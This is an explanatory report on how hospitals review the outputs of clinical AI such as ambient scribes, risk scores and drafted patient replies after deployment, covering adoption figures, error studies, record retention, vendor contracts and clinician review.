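# Who reviews the outputs of clinical AI in routine care

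## The systems in use and the parties around them

Clinical AI is software that estimates a patient's risk, reads a medical image or writes clinical text in routine care. A hospital that uses such a system builds up a record of the system's inputs and outputs, the changes clinicians made and the patients' outcomes. This record is the system's production data, as distinct from the test data its developer used to evaluate it beforehand. If someone reviews the production data, they are arguably the best evidence of whether the system works in that hospital. Production data are unowned when no named person has the duty, access, time and authority to review them and act on the findings.

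An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Once the clinician starts the recording, software separates the clinician's voice from the patient's and transcribes the speech. A large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes an integrated kind of scribe, which puts the draft straight into the patient's electronic record. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes the official account of the visit that the next doctor will rely on.

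SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts a preprint in which Fox and colleagues staged an encounter with a mock patient. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, but then chose a wrist brace instead. One commercial AI scribe produced a note saying the spica had been applied. This result comes from one product in one staged encounter. In a real clinic, the signing clinician would have had only one chance to remove the error.

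Suppose the vendor changes the language model behind the scribe, and mistakes of this sort become twice as common across the hospital without any error message appearing. Each clinician sees only their own drafts, and the IT department sees that the service is running. Who would notice that the notes had become worse depends on what counts as a wrong output, which people are involved with the system, and what kind of checking they do.

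### Three families of system

A predictive model gives a patient a risk score or class. The American Hospital Association's (2026) questionnaire for its yearly survey of hospital information technology gives two examples, early detection of sepsis and flagging of inpatients who are likely to fall. A single score is hard to call right or wrong because it describes the risk across a group. Of 100 patients given a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 should develop it. If only eight do, the model overstates the risk, but one patient staying well does not show that the model is wrong. Hospitals usually set a threshold above which the system sends an alert, and an individual output can then be wrong because it is a false alarm or a miss. A correct alert may also look like a false alarm afterward if a nurse acts on it promptly and prevents the event.

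The output of an image-reading tool is right or wrong as soon as it is produced, because the patient either has the condition at that time or does not. The association's examples are software that flags head CT scans with bleeding inside the skull and software that flags chest x-rays with a collapsed lung. To check the output, a reviewer needs a reference standard, an independent answer to compare it with. For images, this is usually a radiologist's reading. However, radiologists disagree about faint findings, and a radiologist who has already seen the software's mark can no longer give an independent reading.

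The third family, generative AI, produces text such as scribe notes, discharge summaries and draft replies to patients' messages. Two good clinicians would write different notes of the same visit, so the output can't be checked against a single correct answer. Researchers often rate it on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument instead. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* used a version that defines an accurate note as free of incorrect information, a thorough one as free of omissions, and a useful one as relevant to the reader. The trial compared 18 pairs of notes. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' own 34.6, mostly because the scribe's were more thorough and better organised. The scribe's notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. With 18 pairs, a gap that small may be chance, but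 it illustrates how the total score can be higher even when accuracy is lower.

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite overall result, as HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports. They gave audio recordings of five standardised primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers, and blinded raters preferred the human notes in all five. The gap was widest in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The comparison groups probably explain part of the disagreement, since the people in this study were writing notes for research, while the other trial compared the scribe with notes from everyday clinics. Hospitals evaluating a scribe therefore need to specify first what they are comparing it with.

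Errors in drafts also vary in how easily a reader can spot them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an AI scribe in a Dutch-language heart clinic, reports that the scribe wrote pantoprazole, a stomach-acid drug, as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), which is easy to notice. The same clinic once found advice to continue chemotherapy in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. That error is harder to spot because it reads like ordinary medical advice. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, but the draft described her as a vegetarian.

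Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reader has to remember what is missing. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of key clinical elements. These figures are not comparable, because the first counts notes and the second counts items within notes. A draft reply to a patient is judged differently, since it must answer the patient's question and must not make an urgent symptom sound routine.

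### How many hospitals use them

The national figures for the United States come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to each hospital's chief executive, asking that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT answer it. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% had generative AI integrated with the record that year, based on answers from 2,174 hospitals.

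The next round ran from April to October 2025, and its results appeared in October 2026. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI, with 77% using generative AI and 69% using predictive AI. They describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but it includes tools outside the health record, while the 2024 figure of 31.5% did not. The comparable 2025 figure is 61%, so generative AI adoption nearly doubled in a year.

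By contrast, the reported share of hospitals using predictive AI inside the record fell from 71% to 57%, though a real drop that large is unlikely. The 71% excludes hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas the 57% counts them as non-users. That explains only a little of the gap, since the 2024 breakdown by Everson and colleagues includes the unsure hospitals and still adds up to about 68%. The 2025 questionnaire also had a separate question on AI outside the record, and some hospitals may have moved their answers there.

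AI scribes were the most common use in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, followed by risk prediction for inpatients at 70%, help with reading images at 55% and drafting patient messages at 42%. Hospitals with any of the 16 listed uses had about nine on average, and someone would have to review the outputs of each. Even one use can produce a very large number of outputs. Stanford Health Care has used its scribe in more than a million consultations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*.

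Surveys from 2026 itself are smaller and asked different people:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, January to February 2026 | 1,692 US physicians | 72% use AI for at least one task in practice; 28% for notes, charts or billing codes; 19% for draft replies to patients; 17% for help with diagnosis |
| Eliciting Insights, published March 2026 | Executives of 120 US health systems | 75% use or plan to use at least one AI application; 68% for note-taking |
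| Black Book Research, published July 2026 | 507 healthcare executives, informatics leaders and operations staff | 43.2% have a scribe deployed or in limited pilot |

The 81% headline figure in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) includes physicians who are unsure what their practice offers. Its 28% figure for documentation is far below the 73% of hospitals with a scribe, but the two are compatible because a hospital counts as an adopter when some of its clinicians use the tool, and many of the physicians work outside hospitals. The other two surveys come from market-research firms and deserve more caution. Eliciting Insights' *Health Systems Accelerate AI Adoption, with 67% Increase in Multi-Solution Deployment* (2026) combines current and planned use in its 75% figure, which Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in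 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported as current use alone. Black Book Research's *Black Book Poll Finds AI Has Entered the EHR* (2026) combines full deployment with pilots.

Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, estimated scribe adoption using customer information from Epic, the largest US maker of health record software, rather than hospitals' own reports. By June 2025, 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic belonged to a health system that had introduced a scribe or was introducing one. England has no comparable percentage, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, counted 27 scribe products in use there.

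### The parties before and after go-live

Go-live is the day a system's outputs first reach staff in routine care. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the system, and the maker of the health record is often a vendor too. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% had models from their record maker, 68% from other companies and 55% from their own staff. For generative AI outside companies led, with 85%. Most hospitals therefore deal with several suppliers at once, and a scribe from one company commonly runs inside the record software of another. The division of work usually looks something like this:

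| Party | Before go-live | After go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the AI system | Builds and tests the product, supplies evidence to the buyer | Repairs faults, releases new versions, collects user feedback |
| Maker of the health record | Provides the connection through which outputs reach the chart | Maintains the connection, updates the record software |
| Implementation team | Installs and configures the system, trains staff, runs the launch | Supports users for some weeks or months, then moves on |
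| Hospital IT | Checks security, sets up accounts and data feeds | Keeps the service running, answers support requests |
| Clinical department | Decides where the tool fits into the work | Uses the outputs, passes on complaints |
| Quality and safety staff | Advise on risks, if the hospital asks them | Investigate incidents that staff report |
| Individual clinician | Attends training, perhaps joins a pilot | Checks each output and answers for what he or she signs |

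A hospital can also be the vendor. Singapore General Hospital, for example, built its own scribe, Note Buddy. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model that processes the transcripts, so an outside company still has a part in every note.

Every party has duties after launch, but the usual ones don't include checking whether the outputs are still good. For that, a hospital has to create an additional role, a named owner who is formally responsible for one system's performance after go-live. A national authority may not do the checking either. In March 2026 the British health minister Merron (2026), in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government had made no single central assessment of support for AI tools after deployment, and that local NHS organisations were responsible for monitoring. Each organisation was left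 to decide who should do it.

### Case review and aggregate review

Case review is a clinician's check of a single output before acting on it or signing it. Aggregate review is a check of many outputs together, using samples or statistics, to learn how the system is performing. These are separate steps in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, under which users are to review and approve each output before any further action, and the organisation is to run a monitoring framework with ongoing audits of accuracy.

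An invented example shows why checking each output does not reveal a change in the system's error rate. A clinician signs 100 scribe notes a week, and one draft in 100 contains a wrong drug name. After a software update, the rate rises to three in 100. A clinician who catches every error now corrects an average of three a week instead of one. But if errors fall at random, an average of one a week already produces three or more in about one week out of twelve, so the change feels like a bad week. In a hospital with 500 such clinicians, the weekly total rises from about 500 wrong drafts to about 1,500, while chance alone would move it by only a few dozen. Anyone who counted errors across the hospital would see the increase in the first week, but no individual clinician is in a position to do that.

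In practice, clinicians also miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Some failures never come up for case review. When a sepsis model stops receiving laboratory results and sends no alerts, clinicians have no output to check. This is a silent failure, a fault that produces wrong or missing outputs without an error message, and only someone who knows how many alerts a normal week brings can notice it. Similarly, only someone who knows how a model normally performs can notice drift, a change in patients, practice, equipment or data that alters the model's performance after go-live. Agentic AI, which the American Hospital Association added to its 2026 questionnaire, may remove case review from some tasks because it can carry out steps such as scheduling without waiting for a person's approval.

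Aggregate review cannot replace case review either. An auditor who reads 200 of last month's 50,000 notes may estimate the error rate well but won't catch errors affecting the patients in the other 49,800. Statistics can also be ambiguous until someone reads the notes behind them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which emergency notes became shorter with a scribe, and says this could mean efficiency or lost clinical content.

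The two kinds of review overlap in the corrections that clinicians make. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge, a large scribe vendor, told KFF Health News it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after deployment. Edits are easy to collect and come from people who were in the room, but they measure the quality of the notes only as long as clinicians keep correcting the notes. If clinicians grow tired and sign drafts unchanged, the number of edits falls, just as it would if the scribe had improved.

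## The records a system leaves and who can see them

To find out whether fewer edits mean better drafts or less checking, a reviewer has to compare some of the drafts with what the patient and clinician said. The reviewer needs a recording or transcript of the visit, the scribe's original draft, and permission to open both. Many hospitals keep only the signed note in the long term.

### The trail of one scribe note

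In a pilot that *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes, clinicians started the recording with a button in the health record's mobile app. The scribe, DAX Copilot, usually had a draft ready less than a minute after the visit. Physicians Practice (2026) lists what such a visit leaves besides the note: an audio stream, an interim transcript, a draft, and metadata about the visit and the patient. All of these sit with a vendor. The usual division is roughly this:

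| Record | Location | How long it lasts | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Vendor's servers | From no storage at all to six years | Vendor staff, and the clinician in some products |
| Transcript | Vendor's servers | From a day to several years | The clinician and vendor staff |
| Original draft | Vendor's servers, sometimes the health record too | Often as long as the transcript | The clinician and vendor staff |
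| Clinician's edits | The scribe's app or the health record | Depends on the location | The vendor for edits in its app, the hospital for edits in the record |
| Signed note | Health record | As long as the rest of the record | Hospital staff and the patient |
| Model version and prompt | Vendor's servers | Vendors rarely publish this | Vendor staff |

An error can enter at any step between these records, and a reviewer can find the step by comparing each record with the next. Suppose a signed note gives a dose of 50 mg when the patient takes 15 mg. If the recording has "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", the speech recognition failed. If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, the language model introduced the error. If the draft is right and the signed note is wrong, the clinician introduced it. If the patient misspoke, all the records agree, and only an outside source such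 as the pharmacy's list would reveal the error.

Each missing record leaves reviewers unable to distinguish between two possible causes of an error in a note. Without the audio, they can't tell whether the scribe misheard a dose or the speaker misstated it. Without the original draft, they can't tell whether the model made the error or the clinician introduced it while editing. They also can't see the errors that clinicians corrected before signing. A hospital that reviews only signed notes is therefore measuring the scribe and the clinician together. The scribe could get much worse without changing that measurement, as long as clinicians corrected the additional errors.

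### How long the records last

Scribe vendors have no common standard for handling audio, transcripts and notes, according to research by Gerke and Simon cited in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026). Published retention periods vary widely. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and that Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90. Heidi Health's customers can keep transcripts for any period from one to 90 days before they are permanently deleted, according to the company's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* Commure's *Data retention policy* sets a six-year period for audio, transcripts and generated outputs.

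A system can keep records for years but restrict who can see them. When a Commure user deletes a visit, the data stay in encrypted storage for the rest of the six-year retention period, but only authorised staff can open them, for legal and audit purposes. Vendors also give legal reasons both for keeping records and for deleting them. Commure attributes its six-year period to data retention regulations. In *Data Retention in Aura AI Scribe*, Soni cites the "minimum necessary" principle in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as a reason to delete notes and transcripts within 90 days.

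A short retention period can leave reviewers without the transcripts they need for a routine audit. If a product deletes transcripts after 14 days and a reviewer samples notes on the last day of each month, the transcripts from roughly the first half of the month will be gone. The transcript will also be gone when a complaint arrives a month after the visit. Short retention affects vendors too. Mikata Health's *Data Retention* warns customers that choosing deletion after one day will limit the company's ability to troubleshoot.

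There are serious arguments for deleting AI scribe recordings. A recording captures asides that a clinician would leave out of a note, and details about relatives who never agreed to the recording. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that a party to a complaint or malpractice case could request it. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points to the legal exposure when a verbatim transcript differs from the signed note. Patients may also have a right to a copy. HIPAA gives them access to records used to make decisions about patients, and McDermott's *All about AI scribes* advises that whether recordings and transcripts qualify depends on how the institution uses them.

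IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, puts more weight on fear of lawsuits. It reports that hospitals delete transcripts as soon as the note is final, mainly because of malpractice liability, while AI companies keep the data to train future products. Published policies are more mixed. UCLA Health waits two weeks, and several vendors promise permanent deletion.

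NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation could delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The guidance also includes a script for clinicians to tell patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. An organisation that keeps recordings longer but uses the script unchanged would be telling patients something untrue, so it has to decide whether to keep recordings for monitoring before it writes its patient notices.

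As a compromise, Misrai and colleagues propose that the hospital keep audio for a short period with restricted access and then delete it irreversibly. The hospital would delete it either once the clinician has validated the transcript or after a fixed period reserved for quality sampling. The fixed period is more useful for aggregate review, because a clinician may approve the transcript within minutes of the visit. It also limits the loss of privacy. The hospital can check a random sample of visits each week and let the other recordings be deleted when the period ends.

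### The vendor that deleted the audio

The best-known dispute over deletion involves Nabla, a French and American scribe vendor whose product used a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press report, described how Whisper sometimes adds text that no one said. One study found 187 such inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or about 1.4%. Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane also found inventions and judged nearly 40% of them harmful or concerning. One transcript included a made-up drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". OpenAI advised against using the model in high-risk domains.

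Nabla estimated that its tool had transcribed about 7 million medical visits. No one could compare the transcripts with the recordings, because the tool erased the audio. Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, said it did so for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." The investigation didn't establish how often Nabla's own transcripts contained invented text, and no outsider could determine this for those visits without the audio.

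Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own model, based on Whisper, on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio to suppress invented text. The company said it had decided not to store full recordings by default because clinicians overwhelmingly told it that doing so would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. Clinicians could choose to store a visit's audio if their employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented.

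Nabla also described an automatic check that splits each draft into single facts and looks for proof of each one in the transcript and the patient's background information. This check can catch a language model that departs from the transcript. It is much weaker against the failure in the news reports, because a sentence invented by the speech recognition is already in the transcript, so a draft that repeats it will match. Nabla also wrote that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue across 9 million visits. This is only mildly reassuring, because clinicians would have to notice the invented text and take the time to report it.

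On 30 October 2024 Nabla published a test of its own model on the study's 187 problem samples, and concluded that the model was immune to those specific faults. The result is relevant, but Nabla ran the test itself. The test also covered only samples on which Whisper had failed, so it couldn't detect what Nabla's model might invent elsewhere. It was possible only because a research archive had kept the recordings.

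The default has not changed much since. As of June 2026, Nabla's *HIPAA* help page still said that the company never stores audio by default and keeps other medical data for a configurable 14 days. Nabla's *Storage Policy* adds that users get a reminder three days before deletion and that the company can't recover a deleted visit. According to Nabla's privacy page, the usual period doesn't apply to data that users submit as feedback. This exception and the audio opt-in leave some material to review, but clinicians choose which visits it includes. They are unlikely to submit feedback about errors they overlooked, so a reviewer couldn't use this material to estimate the overall error rate.

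### The trail of one risk score

With a risk score, the hospital usually holds more of the records. For example, a sepsis model may run inside the health record and recalculate its score through the day. Its inputs, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, stay in the patient's chart for as long as the chart is kept. The score and any alert normally go into the record software's database, where hospital analysts with the right permissions can see them. If the model runs on an outside vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the full history while the hospital receives only the latest score. The clinician's response is scattered across orders, notes and, in some systems, a recorded reason for dismissing the alert. The outcome is recorded last, perhaps as a diagnosis code after discharge or an admission to another hospital.

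Public retention schedules for scores and alerts are harder to find than those for scribes, so a hospital has to check its own retention settings and whether each new score overwrites the previous one. If it does, a reviewer can't reconstruct what the clinician saw. Recalculating an old score from today's chart may give a number that the model never produced, because staff correct values and enter some of them late.

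A hospital that can link a model's scores to patient outcomes can find problems the vendor has missed or disputes. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes how University of Michigan researchers applied Epic's sepsis model to data from 30,000 patients at the university's hospital. Because they had outcomes as well as scores, they could estimate that the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

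### What each side can't see

Once an AI scribe's draft enters the health record, the vendor may not see later edits, let alone whether a wrong medication list led to an admission. Privacy rules further limit what the vendor can see. Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient information for a hospital signs a business associate agreement, which sets out how the vendor may use it. The sample agreement in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) limits the vendor to the services in the contract and the minimum information they require. If a new function needs additional data, the hospital must approve it in writing and amend the contract. A vendor would need that permission to follow patients' outcomes, and a hospital has good reason to ask how the vendor will use the data.

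In England, organisations decide who may use personal data, and for what, through a process called information governance. NHS England wants the care organisation to be the controller, which decides what the data is used for, and the vendor to follow the controller's instructions. It expects that an organisation adopting a scribe will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks. It also advises involving the right decision makers, who may include the data protection officer and the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person responsible for patient confidentiality. If the assessment covers only note-writing, a team that later wants to keep recordings for review will probably have to reopen it. NHS England planned to publish guidance on evaluation and monitoring, along with other material, during 2026 and 2027.

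The hospital usually can't see the prompt, meaning the vendor's instructions to the language model, or the raw output before the vendor's software filters and formats it. It also may not know which model version wrote a given note. The scribe vendor may not fully know either, if it rents its language model from another company. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of health organisations and their suppliers, warns that hospitals often can't see all the components that come from subcontractors and open-source projects.

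Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because prompts and evaluation methods take work to develop and competitors could copy them. The council's own sample contract treats model architecture, algorithms and performance benchmarks as confidential and forbids the customer from reverse engineering the model. But a hospital doesn't need the prompt to review the outputs. A label such as "version 14" on each output is enough to compare notes from before and after an update, and it reveals nothing a competitor could use.

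Documentation for predictive models has also had gaps. Stanford HAI describes a study, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, that compared the documents for 12 Epic models with 220 recommendations from 15 reporting guidelines. The documents met barely 40% of the recommendations, and few addressed whether performance changed over time. Epic's documentation may have improved since 2021. But even complete documentation describes the model as its developer tested it, so it can't replace a log from the hospital where the model runs.

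### A minimum log

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, sketch how a hospital might oversee software that detects bleeding on head CT scans. A senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers watch for drift, with the help of software that records diagnoses. All of them depend on what the software recorded. Whatever logs the law separately requires, the following items are about the least that later review of a scribe or a risk score can work with:

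| Item in the log | Question that is unanswerable without it |
|---|---|
| Time, patient and user for every run, including runs with no output | Did the system fail silently? |
| Version of the model, prompt and settings | Did an update cause the change? |
| Input as the system received it | Did the model get bad data, or handle good data badly? |
| Output before anyone edited it, including scores too low for an alert | Did the model or the clinician make the error, and how many cases did the model miss? |
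| What the user did with the output | Did staff correct it, act on it or ignore it? |
| Signed note, or the patient's outcome | Was the final result right? |

The version label is easy to overlook. Suppose the vendor first gives half the clinicians the update described earlier, which raises the rate of wrong drug names from 1% of drafts to 3%. If the two groups produce similar numbers of drafts, the hospital's overall rate rises to 2%. A reviewer who can sort the drafts by version will see 1% in one group and 3% in the other, and have good reason to suspect the update. Without version labels, the reviewer sees only a moderate overall rise, which new staff or a busy month might also explain.

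To interpret the outcome after a risk score, a reviewer needs to know how staff responded, because treatment can prevent the event the score predicted. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis alerts developed sepsis, and staff gave early treatment to 30 of the other 80. Some of those 30 may have avoided sepsis because of the alert, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. With a record of the responses, the reviewer can work out this range, but not which of the 30 would have developed sepsis.

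Recording the model's input values matters most when data are missing. If the model treats an absent laboratory result as normal, a patient whose blood test never reached it gets the same reassuring score as a patient whose test was normal. A reviewer can't distinguish the two cases from a log that stores only outputs.

A hospital can maintain such a log without keeping every recording. The version, time and response take up little space and can be logged for every run, while audio and transcripts can be kept for a random sample. The log can also be kept outside the medical record. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends a separate repository for the AI system's record so that the chart remains a clean account of clinical reasoning. This makes the log easier to manage but may not protect it from a court's request.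 Misrai and colleagues would go further and require transcripts to have time stamps, speaker labels and a published word error rate (the share of words the software gets wrong), broken down by language and patient population.

### Contract terms that decide access

Whether a hospital can assemble this log depends largely on what it signs before go-live. Signed contracts are rarely public, but the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide of April 2026 includes sample clauses. They are a buyer's opening position, and the council itself notes that some vendors offer one-sided terms or refuse to sign a hospital's business associate agreement. The numbers below are its suggestions:

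| Term | Sample clause | What the hospital still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership and return | The hospital owns inputs, outputs, feedback and derived insights; the vendor returns the data within 30 days of termination | A regular export while the contract is running |
| Audit | On 30 days' notice, the hospital may inspect the vendor's systems, security and data handling | A right to check the accuracy of outputs |
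| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice with release notes; the hospital tests the update and may delay or reject it | Test cases, and a version label on each output |
| Performance reports | The vendor monitors for drift, reports a fall beyond an agreed limit within 48 hours, and revalidates at least yearly | The measure, the baseline and the limit |
| Retention | The vendor needs approval to change how it retains patient information | A minimum period for each record |
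| Retraining | The vendor may not use the hospital's data to train, validate or improve models without written consent | Separate consent for monitoring |

Two of these clauses can conflict. A vendor can't easily monitor its model for drift without examining the hospital's data, but the retraining clause forbids it to use those data to validate or improve any model without consent. A vendor could reasonably read this as a reason not to monitor for drift. The hospital can avoid the problem by consenting in writing to the use of specified data for performance checks but not for training. The sample agreement also requires the vendor to pass the same restrictions on to any outside AI company that handles patient information, such as one whose model processes transcripts from an AI scribe.

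The performance clause is easier to apply to a risk score than to a scribe. For a risk score, the hospital can set a limit on missed sepsis cases, provided it supplies the outcomes. To measure a scribe's accuracy, the parties first need to agree on what counts as an error, who judges it, and whether to compare the draft with the audio or only with the transcript. Otherwise, a vendor that counts edits and a hospital that samples recordings could both correctly report very different figures for the same month.

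Deadlines and retention periods also need to be compatible. If a hospital gives 30 days' notice of an audit and the vendor deletes transcripts after 14 days, every transcript that existed on the day of the notice will be gone before the inspectors arrive. Likewise, a customer with a right to get its data back at termination can get only what the vendor still holds. Customers should therefore ask vendors the council's questions before signing: what the logs record, how long they last, whether customers can obtain them, and whether the retention policy covers prompt logs.

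## Review of each output by the clinician who uses it

Logs and contract terms matter only if someone examines the outputs, and the clinician who signs the note, sends the message or acts on the score is usually expected to do it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them. Clinicians also have legal duties to review what they sign. The arrangement is attractive because it requires no new post, and the clinician knows the patient and can stop an error before it does harm. Whether it works depends on how many errors clinicians catch.

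### What a real check requires

To check an AI output, a clinician has to compare it with its source as well as read it. The source is the conversation for a scribe note, the patient's message and chart for a draft reply, and the vital signs and laboratory results for a risk score. For many scribe notes, the only source at hand is the clinician's memory, which may have lost details such as exact numbers by the time of review. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and for a quarter of the drafts the gap was about 21 hours or more (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

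Checking also takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. With 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found draft replies to patient messages cut response times by only about 20 seconds. Opening the chart to verify one laboratory value could use up that saving.

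The clinician also needs enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others. It also reports that people defer more to the software when its output is harder to verify independently.

Even a clinician who spots an error may hesitate to reject the output. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right. The clinician may therefore follow the software without believing it, and a log of responses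 would record that as agreement.

### Draft replies to patients

Clinicians often reject AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, several of them pilots in live health records. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined. Clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts in that pilot with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, also found that clinicians used few of them and that nearly all needed editing.

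These figures are only partly reassuring. Clinicians complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, so they may have rejected many drafts for being too long or too effusive rather than wrong. The pilots also used GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026, and clinicians may send more drafts unchanged as the writing improves. The danger is that they will send a draft that reads well but contains an error. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues include, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of its drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Usage rates don't measure how many dangerous drafts clinicians would catch.

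An example in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* shows that a sent message is poor evidence of how the physician checked it. The AI drafted a 103-word reply to a patient with elbow pain, and the physician sent a 59-word reply. The AI's draft already ended with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited it, so the patient would have received the same assurance if the physician had sent the draft unread.

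Time savings are a poor guide to whether the check is working. In one primary care trial in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts may not consistently reduce the burden and could add editing work. Even a sharp fall in the time per message would be as ambiguous as a fall in edits to scribe notes.

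### Errors and edits in scribe notes

During two months in 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error would pose a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. Among the errors rated most serious were a wrong dose in the treatment plan and an incorrect statement that the patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

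The true rate may be higher, because the physicians rated drafts of their own visits and any errors they missed were not counted. The hospital had also asked these volunteers to look for errors, so they probably read more carefully than usual. About a third of the drafts raised any concern, far below the 70% with errors in a study that *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites. Part of that gap may come from differences in who counted the errors. Self-audit is common in this research. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also asked clinicians to audit random notes themselves, and describes independent validation as difficult because the underlying models are proprietary.

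Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing figures from the vendor. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. That share isn't alarming in itself, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction. However, the study reports error ratings and edits separately, so it is unclear whether the unedited notes were the ones without errors. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, and differences in the drafts alone can't easily explain so wide a range.

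Clinicians often edit AI-drafted notes for reasons other than accuracy, so heavy editing does not prove careful checking, and a clinician who rewrites half a draft could still miss a wrong dose. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge's scribe. Seventeen mentioned editing to keep the record accurate, while 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to review. Many also added details that insurers require for billing.

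Review can remove errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, words misheard by speech recognition are often easier to spot than a language model's plausible errors.

### Experiments with wrong advice

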